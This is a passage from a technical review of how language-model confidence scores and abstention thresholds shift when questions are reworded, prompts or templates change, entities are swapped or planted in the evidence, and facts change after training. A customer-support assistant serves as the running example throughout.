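With a single wording and raw probabilities, the mismatch lowered set coverage by only half a point on the general benchmarks. With 3,000 calibration and 3,000 test questions, the uncertainty on each benchmark is about 1.5 points, so that drop is well within noise. On MedQA, however, coverage fell by 5.5 points. On MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, it fell by between 2 and 3 points for Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3-small. These losses are real, but much smaller than the largest ones from a change of temperature, described earlier.

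Part of the drop on MedQA may come from paraphrases that lost information. When a paraphrase failed its checks, the pipeline prompted for a single line of at most 20 words, but medical exam questions often use many more words to describe a patient. If the rewording dropped a symptom, it made the question harder as well as changing its phrasing.

The paraphrase-aware score is Xin and colleagues' proposed remedy. For every question, in calibration and in use, it works as follows:

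1. A language model writes six paraphrases of the question.
2. The main model reads each paraphrase together with the answer options, and the method takes the hidden state from its last layer.
3. A small classifier, trained on labelled questions, turns each hidden state into a probability for every option.
4. The method subtracts each probability from one and averages the results over the six paraphrases.

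For option y of question x, with paraphrases x₁ to x₆, this gives the nonconformity score

S(x, y) = (1/6) × Σⱼ (1 − P(y | xⱼ))

The average excludes the original wording. If paraphrasing a customer's version of a question produces the same distribution of sentences as paraphrasing the archived version, both versions receive scores from the same distribution and the guarantee still holds. Xin and colleagues call this condition distributional closedness, and real paraphrasers can meet it only approximately. For example, if a customer leaves out a router's model number, paraphrasing the message cannot restore it.

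They also prove that if the paraphraser meets the condition only approximately, set coverage can be off by at most mε, where m is the number of paraphrases and ε measures how far the paraphraser departs from the condition. With six paraphrases and an ε of 0.02, the bound allows an error of 12 percentage points. The good results in the table are therefore stronger evidence for the method than the theorem is.

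Despite the method's name, the trained classifier reduces set size much more than the paraphrases do. On semi-reworded questions, replacing raw probabilities with the classifier cut the average set from 2.89 options to 1.37, even though the classifier had trained only on original questions and saw one wording at a time. Using paraphrases in both training and scoring cut it slightly further, to 1.33.

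Paraphrases had a clearer effect on consistency. Xin and colleagues counted how many options entered or left the prediction set when they reworded a question. The average was 0.36 options for raw probabilities, 0.20 for the classifier with one wording and 0.17 with six. Averaging raw probabilities over paraphrases raised their figure to 0.58. Set coverage is an average over questions, so it can stay at 90% while individual customers get different options depending on how they ask.

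### Changing the instruction template

Salem and colleagues ran a similar test on the instruction template, this time with an answering threshold. They calibrated Qwen3-4B on ARC Challenge with a standard template and a risk budget of 10%. They then kept the threshold and switched to a template in formal academic language or one with an instruction to reason step by step.

| Template | Threshold | Coverage | Selective risk | Wrong answers per 1,000 questions |
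|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Own | 86.9% | 7.3% | 63 |
| Formal | Old | 90.0% | 7.8% | 70 |
| Step-by-step | Old | 67.4% | 20.3% | 137 |
| Step-by-step | Recalibrated | 36.0% | 6.7% | 24 |

The formal template was harmless, and recalibrating for it changed nothing. The step-by-step template led to twice the permitted risk, even though the system answered fewer questions than before. As with the change of mix described earlier, lower coverage did not mean that abstention was working.

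Salem and colleagues attribute the failure to the model spreading its probability more widely under the reasoning prompt. That explains why coverage fell, but by itself it would only make the system more cautious. The risk rose because answers with a given score were wrong more often, possibly because the score comes from the probabilities of the answer options, and a model told to reason first may not have settled on an option when the system reads them.

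Recalibration corrected the risk but nearly halved coverage. The company could reuse its labelled questions to recalibrate, as it could after a change of temperature. Salem and colleagues say this requires a few hundred examples run through the new template. The experiment covers only one model and one benchmark, so 20.3% is not an estimate for other systems. But it shows that developers need to recheck the threshold after editing the template, and that they cannot tell from the size of an edit whether it will be harmless.

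### Robustness, stability and sensitivity

*Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) proposes three ways to measure how the score changes with wording. None of them requires knowing which answers are correct.

Robustness concerns the prompt. For each question, take the prompts whose answers mean the same as the answer to a default prompt, and compute the standard deviation (SD) of their confidence scores. Averaged over N questions,

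Robustness = 1 − (1/N) × Σᵢ SD(scores across those prompts)

Stability and sensitivity concern the answer. Sample several answers to one prompt and group them by meaning. Call the largest group A and the smallest B, and let D be the average absolute difference between scores in two groups. Then

Stability = 1 − (1/N) × Σᵢ SD(scores in A)

Sensitivity = (1/N) × Σᵢ |D(A, B) − D(A, A)|

Suppose the support assistant gives three replies that mean 30 days, with scores of 0.78, 0.80 and 0.82, and two that mean 14 days, with scores of 0.60 and 0.62. The standard deviation in the larger group is 0.016, so stability for this question is 0.984. Scores differ by an average of 0.19 between the groups and 0.018 within the larger group, counting each score's comparison with itself as zero. Sensitivity is the difference between these two averages, 0.172. A good score should have high values on all three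 measures, because it should change when the meaning changes but not when only the wording does.

Xia and colleagues tested ten confidence methods on eleven models, ranging from 7-billion-parameter models to GPT-4o, using four sets of factual questions. They measured robustness with ten versions of the instruction, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question". For stability and sensitivity, they sampled ten answers per question. The table shows the average results across the models for six of the methods on PopQA, a set of questions about both famous and obscure subjects.

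| Method | ECE | AUROC | Robustness | Stability | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.39 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.20 |
| P(True): the model judges its own answer | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.25 |
| SAPLMA: probe after the answer | 0.14 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| P(IK): probe after the question | 0.08 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Stated confidence | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.07 |
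| Attention score: computed from attention weights | 0.05 | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.05 |

Nearly all the methods look steady, partly because of the scale. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so their standard deviation cannot exceed 0.5. In a simulation by Xia and colleagues, even a random score reached a stability of 0.72. A robustness of 0.95 means an average standard deviation of 0.05, which is enough to move an answer's score from 0.82 to 0.77, below a threshold of 0.80.

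Sensitivity is low throughout, and P(IK), the probability that "I know", shows why a steady score can be uninformative. A probe computes P(IK) from the model's hidden state at the end of the question, before the model has written any answer. Every answer to a question therefore gets the same score, so stability is perfect and sensitivity is zero.

Calibration and ranking metrics do not reveal whether a score can distinguish right answers from wrong ones to the same question. In the same simulation, a score that depended only on the question's difficulty could not do this, but distinguishing easy questions from hard ones was enough to give it an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83.

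For a system that gives one answer per question, such a score may be good enough. On PopQA, P(IK) ranked answers slightly better than P(True), even though only P(True) takes the answer into account. The score becomes a problem when rewording the question changes the reply. If one customer is told "30 days" and another "14 days", P(IK) may be 0.9 for both replies, although at least one is wrong. The robustness measure misses this case too, because it leaves out every prompt whose answer differs in meaning from the default one. Xia and colleagues also reworded only the instructions, not the questions, so their results do not directly cover customers' phrasing. They excluded methods based on agreement between samples.

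A better test includes some changes that should move the score and some that should not. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) does this for a measure of uncertainty about a described situation, because a constant output would otherwise appear perfectly stable. At least 93.8% of paraphrases left the estimate within a margin fixed in advance, and changes to the evidence moved it in the expected direction. Reordering the evidence also affected the estimate, though it should not have. A telephone company could build a similar test from pairs of questions, some worded differently but with the same answer, and others worded almost identically but with different answers.

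### The same answer under a different confidence prompt

Rewording a prompt usually changes the model's answer as well as its score, so it is hard to tell how much of the change in score comes from the measurement rather than from the new answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, separated the two by keeping each answer fixed and changing only the text before it when they measured the probability of the answer's tokens. They tested five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four datasets, for a total of 20 settings.

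In each setting, the model had answered a prompt asking for its best guess and the probability that the guess was right. Kim and Kang measured the token probability of the guess under that prompt and under one with only the question and the word "Answer:". They took the geometric mean over the tokens to remove the effect of length.

| Where they read the probability | Mean score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
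| Bare question | 0.149 | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Prompt that produced the answer | 0.732 | 0.308 | 0.757 |

A threshold of 0.5 would block the average answer in one context and pass it in the other, though the answers are identical. This difference does not show up in the ECE because the score was mostly too low under the bare prompt and always too high under the original one, and the average errors happen to be almost equal in size. The ranking also changed, and AUROC was better under the original prompt in all 20 settings. Recalibrating the bare scores with an increasing function could not recover the better AUROC.

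Most of the change came from the instruction to give only a short guess. When Kim and Kang moved the word "Answer:" from the user's message to the start of the model's reply, the AUROC fell slightly, to 0.549. When they also added this instruction, without asking the model for its confidence, the AUROC rose to about 0.72.

This seems to conflict with the robustness of 0.95 that Xia and colleagues found for token probabilities on PopQA. But their ten prompts all asked for a short answer in slightly different words, and they scored each answer under the prompt that produced it. Kim and Kang compared prompts with and without such an instruction, and scored answers in contexts where the model had not written them. Small edits to an instruction may therefore be fairly safe, but scoring an answer under a different kind of prompt is not. A developer could easily do this by accident, for instance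 by logging replies and later computing their probabilities with a shorter prompt to save money.

Stated confidence has a similar weakness when a model rates an answer supplied by someone else. On TriviaQA, Kim and Kang gave models correct answers in two accepted forms, the dataset's reference form and the first alternative on its list. The models' confidence was 0.114 higher on average for the reference form, which is closer to how the models themselves write. Across all four datasets, their confidence was only 0.056 higher for a correct answer than for a plausible wrong one. The form of an answer can therefore affect the rating more than its correctness does. If a company uses one model to check another's replies, it should calibrate the checker on that other model's replies, in the form the checker will receive them.

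### Sampling across paraphrases

If one phrasing misrepresents the model's uncertainty, the system can ask the question in several ways. Agreement-based methods already sample several answers to the same question. Paraphrase sampling uses the same number of answers but spreads them over different wordings, which approximates the average Q(c) from earlier.

It also allows the system to split the variance of the answers into two parts:

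total variance = average variance within a phrasing + variance between the phrasings' averages

Suppose the assistant answers three phrasings of the refund question twice each. Write 1 for "30 days" and 0 for "14 days".

| Phrasing | Two answers | Average | Variance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| "How long is the refund window?" | 1, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| "How many days do I have to send this back?" | 1, 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
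| "When is it too late to return my router?" | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

Three of the six answers are 1, so the total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The average variance within a phrasing is 0.25/3, or 0.083. The averages for the three phrasings are 1, 0.5 and 0, which have a variance of 0.167. The two parts add up to 0.25, so two thirds of the variance comes from differences between phrasings. If the system had sampled only the first phrasing, it might have received "30 days" six times, and the model would have appeared certain.

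Some variance between phrasings arises by chance, because averages of two answers differ even when the wording has no effect. Cox and colleagues set the baseline share at one divided by the number of answers per phrasing, which is 50% here. A share of 67% from six answers is therefore only weak evidence that the model is sensitive to wording, and a reliable estimate needs many questions.

Cox and colleagues represent each answer as a list of numbers that reflects its similarity to the other answers, since real answers are not just ones and zeros. Their uncertainty score is the sum of the variances over all positions in the list. They tested the method on 1,000 questions from each of two datasets. The table gives the AUROC for GPT-3.5.

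| Sampling plan | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 phrasing, 6 answers | 0.790 | 0.668 |
| 6 phrasings, 1 answer each | 0.849 | 0.696 |
| 1 phrasing, 12 answers | 0.835 | 0.692 |
| 4 phrasings, 3 answers each | 0.874 | 0.711 |

On both datasets, six answers to six phrasings did at least as well as twelve answers to one phrasing, although the difference is within the variation between runs. The gain does not depend on the variance measure, since paraphrasing also raised the AUROC of semantic entropy on TriviaQA from 0.756 to 0.803 with six answers. Paraphrasing did not reduce accuracy, whereas raising the temperature improved AUROC but lowered accuracy. Generating the paraphrases does require extra computation.

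Paraphrase sampling should help with some of the confident errors described earlier, where a model repeats one wrong answer. Other phrasings may expose an error that depends on the wording. But if the model has learned a false or outdated fact, it will probably give the same wrong answer however the customer asks.

The benefit also varies by model. With twelve answers on TriviaQA, spreading them over six phrasings raised the AUROC of Llama 2-Chat from 0.792 to 0.836. For Llama 2-Base, the same model before training on human preferences, the AUROC rose only from 0.875 to 0.881. Cox and colleagues suggest that preference training makes a model more sensitive to wording. This comparison covers only one pair of models, and all the models in the study are now old. Models like GPT-4.1 change their answers less often when a question is reworded, so paraphrase sampling may well help them less.

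### When rewording helps

Rewording can also make a model more accurate. In *When AI Rewrites, Classifiers Relax*, Shroff (2026) had two small language models rewrite 5,000 Yelp reviews while preserving their sentiment. A classifier based on RoBERTa, an older and much smaller type of language model, then labelled the originals and the rewrites.

| Reviews | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 82.2% | 0.056 |
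| Rewritten by Gemma4-E4B | 86.0% | 0.029 |
| Rewritten by Qwen3.5-4B | 88.0% | 0.045 |

Shroff attributes this to the classifier having learned sentiment from tweets. Yelp reviews are longer and full of personal turns of phrase, and the rewriting made them shorter and more typical. This is still a distribution shift, but it moves the input closer to the training data.

The gain may instead come from adding a second, more capable model, which the experiment does not rule out. To preserve a review's sentiment, the rewriting model has to work out what that sentiment is, and if it then states it more plainly, it has done part of the classifier's job. Shroff counts 291 improvements and 282 losses among the labels that changed with the Qwen versions, which would raise accuracy by 0.2 points rather than 5.8. Rewording also did not help in every case, as a simple word-list classifier did worse on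 the Gemma versions than on the originals.

For a question-answering system, the result suggests putting a rewriter in front to turn customers' messages into the kind of question the model handles well. This could help with rambling or misspelled messages, but could hurt if the rewriter drops a detail the answer depends on. Rewording did not improve results for Xin and colleagues, whose questions were already clean. With raw probabilities and one wording, the fully reworded setting needed slightly larger sets than the normal one to reach the same coverage.

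A company that adds a rewriter should also pass its calibration questions through it. Otherwise it recreates the semi-reworded setting, in which set coverage on MedQA was 85.0%, compared with 89.0% when both sets of questions were reworded the same way. This takes little work, because the existing labels still apply. The company can match customers' own phrasing only by calibrating on real messages.

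## Swapping the people, places and things in a question

Customers often ask for the same kind of fact about different people, places or things. Changing the name in a question can leave the task unchanged, make it harder, or make the supplied text contradict what the model learned in training. A good confidence score should change differently in each case.

Suppose a repair log records that Maria Lopez reported a fault and Tom Reed fixed it, and someone asks a model who fixed it. Renaming means replacing "Tom Reed" with another name, such as "Ashvith Rao", wherever it appears. The right answer is now "Ashvith Rao", and the log supports it just as well, so the model's accuracy and confidence should both stay the same.

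Asking the same question about a different entity is a bigger change. Customers who used to ask how many devices the company's best-selling router can connect might start asking about a model the company sold for a few months in 2014. The answer changes, and the question is probably harder because the training text contained less about the old router. The score should fall along with accuracy, so that more of these questions go to staff.

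A swap can also happen in the evidence. Suppose a user asks who directed *The Godfather* and supplies a document that names Steven Spielberg instead of Francis Ford Coppola. If the instructions say to answer only from the document, the model should answer "Spielberg", and high confidence is appropriate. If they say the document may contain errors, the model should answer "Coppola", perhaps with slightly lower confidence.

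### Renaming tests on BERT-era models

Early renaming tests used BERT, a small language model that Google released in 2018 and researchers trained further for each task. *What's in a Name?* (2020) replaced names in a text with others of the same type, trying 50 replacements per text, and counted how often the model's prediction stayed the same for all 50. Changing a company name left 87% of predictions unchanged when the model had to decide whether two sentences meant the same thing. Changing a person's name left only 13% unchanged when the model had to work out which words in a document referred to that person.

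This test is strict, since a failure on one name in 50 counts as a failure overall. But the names also had a large effect on output quality. On the second task, the model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 76 with the original names, 61 with the worst replacements and 88 with the best. On SQuAD, where the model answers a question by picking out a phrase from a passage, changing the person named in the question lowered the score only from 82.0 to 81.9.

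In *On the Robustness of Reading Comprehension Models to Entity Renaming*, Yan, Xiao and colleagues (2021) renamed the answer itself throughout the passage, the question and the answer key, as in the repair log example. The table shows how often BERT then gave exactly the right answer.

| Names used | SQuAD | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 81.2% | 73.4% |
| Names of other answers in the test set | 78.7% | 59.0% |
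| Real names from public databases | 78.8% | 50.4% |
| Random strings of letters | 76.9% | 25.4% |

Yan and colleagues attribute the difference between the datasets to how they were built. For SQuAD, annotators marked each answer in a passage that supports it. TriviaQA's passages come from the web and contain the answer, but may not support it. A model trained on such passages can do well by learning which names tend to be answers, for example by choosing Jack Higgins whenever the question asks for an author. Replacing place names lowered accuracy the most, from 76.4% to 40.1% on TriviaQA. Some of the automatic replacements were faulty, but the same procedure lowered accuracy only a little on SQuAD, so faulty replacements are unlikely to be the main cause of the drop.

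Both studies show that renaming can lower accuracy, but neither measured whether the models' confidence falls with it. Newer studies measure confidence more often, but most of them compare famous entities with obscure ones or change the evidence.

### Familiarity as a source of confidence

Famous names appear in many contexts in a model's training data, and the model learns strong associations between those names and other words. When a question contains a famous name, the model gives the associated words high probability whether or not they answer the question. For example, Barack Obama's name often appears near Chicago, so a model may give Chicago as his birthplace with high confidence, although he was born in Honolulu.

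Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, tested whether such errors look different from right answers inside the model. They gave Llama 3 8B 12,293 prompts of the form "Barack Obama was born in the city of", and it completed 3,506 correctly. For each error, they blocked the connections through which the name influences the rest of the text and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. If the change was larger than the average for right answers, they classed the error as associated, meaning the model had relied on what it had learned about the name. They found 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones, such as guessing "Portland" as the birthplace of a little-known person.

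They then measured how well several signals separate right answers from each type of error.

| Signal | AUROC, associated errors | AUROC, unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| Probe on the last hidden state | 0.69 | 0.93 |

The probability of the answer performs almost exactly like a count of page views, which doesn't take the answer into account. Both are good at catching guesses about obscure subjects but useless for catching errors based on familiar associations. The probe does somewhat better but is still weak. Mistral 7B showed the same pattern.

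Some of this similarity comes from how Cheang and colleagues sorted the errors. They classed errors as associated if they depended on the name as strongly as right answers do, so associated errors and right answers were bound to look alike in some respects. The sorting probably also favours confident errors, because blocking the name can change a concentrated set of probabilities more than one already spread out. But even if 0.49 exaggerates the problem, associated errors make up 16% of all the errors, which is enough to matter.

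Associated errors are concentrated among famous subjects. In the least popular group, 5% of answers were right, 1% were associated errors and 94% were unassociated errors. In the most popular group, the shares were 52%, 14% and 34%. If a threshold removed only the unassociated errors in the most popular group, 66 of every 100 answers would remain, and 14 of those would be wrong, for a selective risk of 21%.

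Models' stated confidence also partly tracks how famous the subject of a question is. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) used 200 questions from PopQA, half about the dataset's most viewed Wikipedia subjects and half about its least viewed. Models rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The table compares how strongly these ratings correlate with the subject's fame and with whether the model had answered the question correctly in an earlier test.

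| Model | Correlation with fame | Correlation with earlier correctness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.38 | 0.39 |

For three of the five models, fame predicted confidence better than knowledge did. The effect of fame was a single step, from a typical rating of 3 for obscure subjects to 5 for famous ones. Within the obscure half, fame had no measurable relation to confidence, while earlier correctness had a weak one (correlation 0.13). That explains only about 2% of the variation in the ratings, but it shows that stated confidence contains some information about the specific fact. The lack of a fame effect there is less informative, because subjects chosen for their very few page views differ little in fame.

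Each model also gave its ratings after reading a document that named a wrong entity, so they may differ from the ratings it would give to a plain question.

Familiarity is a useful signal for deciding when a model should abstain, because models know more about famous things. But it misleads when a question is about an obscure fact about a famous subject. If customers start asking about a rarely used setting on the best-selling router, the familiar name may keep the familiarity score high while accuracy falls.

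### Common and rare entities

Several studies compare questions about common entities with questions about rare ones. These questions can differ in more than the name, so the comparison is not a true swap. It is closest to one when the questions follow a template, as in PopQA, where "Who directed X?" appears with many films. Even then, the common and rare groups may contain different mixes of templates.

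*One Score, Two Decisions* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on diagnosing rare diseases. Each model received a list of a patient's symptoms and other findings and returned up to five possible diagnoses with stated confidence. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-VL-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters.

| | Less rare diseases | Ultra-rare diseases |
|---|---|---|
| First diagnosis correct | 40.6% | 4.3% |
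| ECE of stated confidence | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| AUROC of average token log-probability | 0.79 | 0.36 |

An AUROC of 0.36 means that wrong diagnoses usually had higher likelihoods than right ones, so keeping only diagnoses above a likelihood threshold would tend to select errors. One plausible reason is that the model produces the names of common diseases more easily, and these are wrong in ultra-rare cases. The model got so few ultra-rare cases right that the estimate is imprecise, but its confidence interval lies below 0.5.

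The same model's stated confidence was far too high on the ultra-rare cases but still ranked the answers well, with an AUROC of 0.905, like the invented Score B in the earlier comparison of calibration and ranking. Stated confidence ranked answers much less well in smaller models, with an AUROC of 0.571 for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 0.509 for Llama 3.1 8B.

The minimum abstention rate given earlier also applies here. The 32B model diagnosed 4.3% of ultra-rare cases correctly, so it could answer at most 8.6% of them if half its answers had to be right. But a threshold on its stated confidence selected 16% of cases, and only 16% of those were correct. DeepSeek-V4-Pro with reasoning is a stronger model and got 22.4% of ultra-rare cases right, so its limit is higher. It was right on about 79% of the tenth of cases in which it was most confident, if ties in confidence are broken in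 its favour.

Jiang and colleagues also tested a certified threshold on new diseases, using a simpler program that ranks diseases by matching symptoms to reference profiles. When calibration and test cases could share diseases, risk exceeded the certified limit in 13% to 23% of random splits. When the test diseases were absent from the calibration set, the range was 11% to 44%. Answers for cases of the same disease tend to be right or wrong together, like those for the near-identical outage messages in the earlier example.

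Product recommendation is a clearer example of silent failure, in which errors rise but confidence scores do not change. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, Ravikumar (2026) asked four models to recommend ten items to each of about 300 users per catalogue, and counted a recommendation as correct if the item existed in the catalogue. On a catalogue of Amazon toys, 52.1% of Mistral Large's recommendations were correct for users whose next item was relatively popular, but only 28.2% were correct for other users. Its average confidence was essentially unchanged, so its expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.342 to 0.588. Claude Sonnet 4.6's share of correct recommendations fell from 50.0% to 40.0%, also with little change in confidence.

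Ravikumar then used conformal calibration to set an abstention threshold on the stated confidence. Across 48 combinations of model, catalogue and setting, the best result lowered the share of non-existent items by 1.65 percentage points, and the share rose in 18 combinations. The method guaranteed only that most real items would pass the threshold, and the confidence scores contained too little information to separate real items from non-existent ones. Average confidence for each model and catalogue stayed between 67 and 86 out of 100, while the share of real items ranged from 39% to 99%.

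The confidence prompt may partly explain this. Ravikumar suggests that the models rated how good a recommendation was rather than whether the item existed. The popularity groups are also an indirect measure, because they depend on an item held back from each user's history, not on the items the model recommended.

On PopQA, abstention helped with both common and rare facts. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote a prompt that asks for a confidence rating, lists principles such as not making assumptions without evidence, and gives the score for each outcome: 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know". A model that maximised its expected score would answer only when its probability of being right, p, exceeded 70%, because only then is the expected score for answering, 2p − 1, greater than 0.4.

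Over the whole dataset, GPT-5 mini answered 97% of questions under a plain prompt, and 53% of its answers were wrong. With the new prompt, it answered 56% of questions, and 36% of its answers were wrong. A well-calibrated model that followed the points would keep that error rate at or below 30%. Zong and colleagues also compared the third of PopQA with the most popular subjects to the third with the least popular. Adding the reward for abstaining, and then the principles, lowered selective risk in both groups, with a larger drop in percentage points for the least popular subjects.

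Part of that larger gain is expected, because models make more errors on rare subjects and abstention can therefore remove more of them. The comparison does not show that the two groups end up with the same risk. A company needs equal risk to keep one threshold while its questions move towards rarer products.

### Popular wrong answers

Familiarity can also affect the choice between answers. In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026) wrote multiple-choice questions that controlled the Wikipedia popularity of the wrong options. Averaged over the models, confidence stayed between 0.54 and 0.59 however popular the chosen option was. But accuracy fell from 45% when the model chose an option of low popularity to 3% when it chose a highly popular one.

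This apparent silent failure may arise because Abdallah and colleagues grouped the results by the option that the model chose. Few of the right answers are highly popular, and in two of the six versions of each question, every wrong option is more popular than the right one. A popular option is therefore usually wrong. If a program guessed at random with a constant confidence of 25%, its accuracy would also fall steeply while its confidence stayed the same.

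The controlled part of the study is more informative because it keeps the question and the right answer fixed and swaps only the wrong options. These are the accuracies on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining several facts.

| Model | Wrong options chosen at random | All more popular than the right answer | All less popular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 44.9% | 45.5% | 44.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.0% | 42.0% | 41.8% |
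| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.1% | 58.7% | 67.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.8% | 55.4% | 64.6% |

Popular wrong options lowered accuracy by 6 to 7 points for the two larger models, with no loss for the two smaller ones. However, a model can prefer popular names without becoming less accurate. DeepSeek-V2-Lite got 31% of these questions right whether the wrong options were random or popular. With the popular ones, it chose one of the two most popular options 66% of the time, compared with about 46% if its errors had been spread evenly, so it mostly switched to popular names on questions it would have got wrong anyway.

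### Planting a wrong entity in the evidence

Experiments that change the evidence come closer to a true swap, because the question and the model stay the same. Jeripity Venkata's tests gave each model a document that named a wrong entity, such as a different film director. Confidence partly reflected the conflict. On obscure subjects, it averaged 2.98 out of 5 when the model adopted the wrong entity and 4.42 when it gave the right answer. On famous subjects, the averages were 4.02 and 4.84, so a confidence threshold of 4 would let many of these errors through.

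The meaning of a model's confidence rating depends on its instructions. When Jeripity Venkata told models to answer only from the document, they adopted its entity 95% to 99% of the time, and their confidence concerned what the document said rather than what was true. Across all prompts, the correlation between confidence and adopting the wrong entity was −0.23 for GPT-4o and about zero for Claude Sonnet 4.6. On obscure subjects, without the document-only prompt, it was −0.73 for GPT-4o and −0.59 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A single confidence threshold is unlikely to work for a company that uses both kinds of instruction.

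Qian (2026), in *From Unreliable to Usable*, tested planted entities in reports on cyberattacks. Two low-cost models had to extract the group responsible and the software vulnerabilities it had used. Qian added one false sentence to each report instead of replacing the true information. The table shows how often the models accepted the planted entity in 45 test cases.

| Inserted sentence | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GLM-5.3-Flash |
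|---|---|---|
| Links a fake vulnerability to the attack | 95.6% | 100% |
| Blames the wrong organisation | 73.3% | 95.6% |
| Mentions a fake vulnerability but marks it as unrelated | 26.7% | 4.5% |

A model that has to extract what a report contains can reasonably accept the first two kinds of sentence. The last row is a clear reading error, but the models' confidence was still above average when they made it. Across all planted entities, stated confidence averaged 98.0 for DeepSeek and 85.6 for GLM, about the same as for true entities. Planted entities also appeared in 89% of repeated samples. Repeated sampling cannot reliably expose them because every sample comes from the same altered report.

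This differs from the film example, where confidence fell when models accepted a wrong director from the document. A model may have learned in training who directed a film, and the document can conflict with that. It is less likely to have learned which vulnerability a particular attack used, so a report about the attack is less likely to conflict with its training. Most of what a support assistant reads about customers' accounts is similarly unlikely to be in its training data, and high confidence in an answer about an account shows only that the answer matches the text.

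The opposite failure, relying on memory over the text, matters when a company uses one model to grade another. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave models a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and asked whether the candidate was correct according to the reference. They then replaced the reference with a wrong entity. A judge that follows its instructions should accept candidates that match the new reference and reject those that match the old one. The table shows the judges' accuracy on science questions when the replacement was a random answer of the same type.

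| Judge | Original reference | Swapped reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

The main error was rejecting candidates that matched the swapped reference. A judge that rejected every candidate would score 50%, close to the results for GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B. The drop almost disappeared when the new reference agreed with the judge's own answer, which suggests that the cause was a conflict between the reference and the judge's memory rather than general difficulty with the task. Familiarity mattered here too, since judges did worse when the swapped-in person was famous than when the person was obscure.

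Some random replacements were absurd, such as naming an unrelated person as the best goalkeeper, and a human grader might also suspect a mistake. Plausible replacements caused smaller drops, but GPT-4o still lost 22 points on the science questions. Asking it to reason step by step reduced that loss to 18 points but increased the loss with random replacements from 49 to 66. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on each of the four datasets, so the choice of judge matters more than the prompt.

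These experiments measured verdicts rather than confidence, but companies often use verdicts as the labels for setting a threshold. A judge that rejects right answers because they conflict with its memory will make the measured error rate too high and the threshold too strict, while one that accepts wrong answers because they agree with its memory will make the threshold too loose. A company can check for both errors by changing the reference answers to some questions and counting how often the judge's verdict changes as it should.

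## Facts that change after training

The correct answer to a question can change over time, as when the telephone company cuts its refund window, and so can the questions customers ask. Some questions also become harder to interpret, because as records build up, more questions have different answers for different dates. "What does the Basic plan cost?" could mean today's price or the price in a customer's 2023 contract, and the assistant has to work out which.

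New questions are the easiest of these changes to notice because they appear in the logs, but their effect on accuracy is hard to predict. In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) tested two versions of GPT-5.6 on benchmark questions from different years. Accuracy was higher for later years on questions about news articles, but lower on predicting which papers a scientific article cites. Across 19 open models and 12 dated datasets, predicting a year's accuracy from the previous year's gave an average error about a third smaller than using the average of all earlier years. This is a reason to calibrate on recent questions, although one year of labels provides fewer answers for certifying a threshold.

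### Knowledge cutoffs

A knowledge cutoff is the date when a model's training data ends. Developers usually publish a single date, but a model's knowledge can drop off in stages before then.

Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) selected 1,713 questions for *LLMLagBench* that nobody could have answered reliably before the news events they concern. The events span 2021 to 2025, with about seven questions a week. A second model graded each answer from 0 to 2, and a statistical method then searched for dates when the average grade changed abruptly.

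| Model | Cutoff stated by developer | Measured changes |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | February 2023, May 2024 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2023 |

Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 on events before February 2023, 0.93 on events between its two measured dates and 0.05 on later ones. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that a model with this pattern was trained mainly on data up to early 2023, and then on a smaller selection of newer text. The scores may also fall because people keep writing about an event for years, so any training set contains less about recent events than about older ones.

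The prompt told models to write "I don't know" when they did not know the answer, and Claude Sonnet 4 declined 29% of questions in the first period, 47% in the second and 95% in the third. A drop in the average grade can therefore mean that a model is less willing to answer, not just that it knows less. This difference matters a lot to a company. GPT-OSS-120B declined only 32% of questions about events after September 2023 and averaged 0.19, so it must have answered many of them wrongly.

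Asking the model for its cutoff is not a reliable alternative. Grok-4 gave a date a year too early, and GPT-OSS-120B gave September 2021, two years before the measured change.

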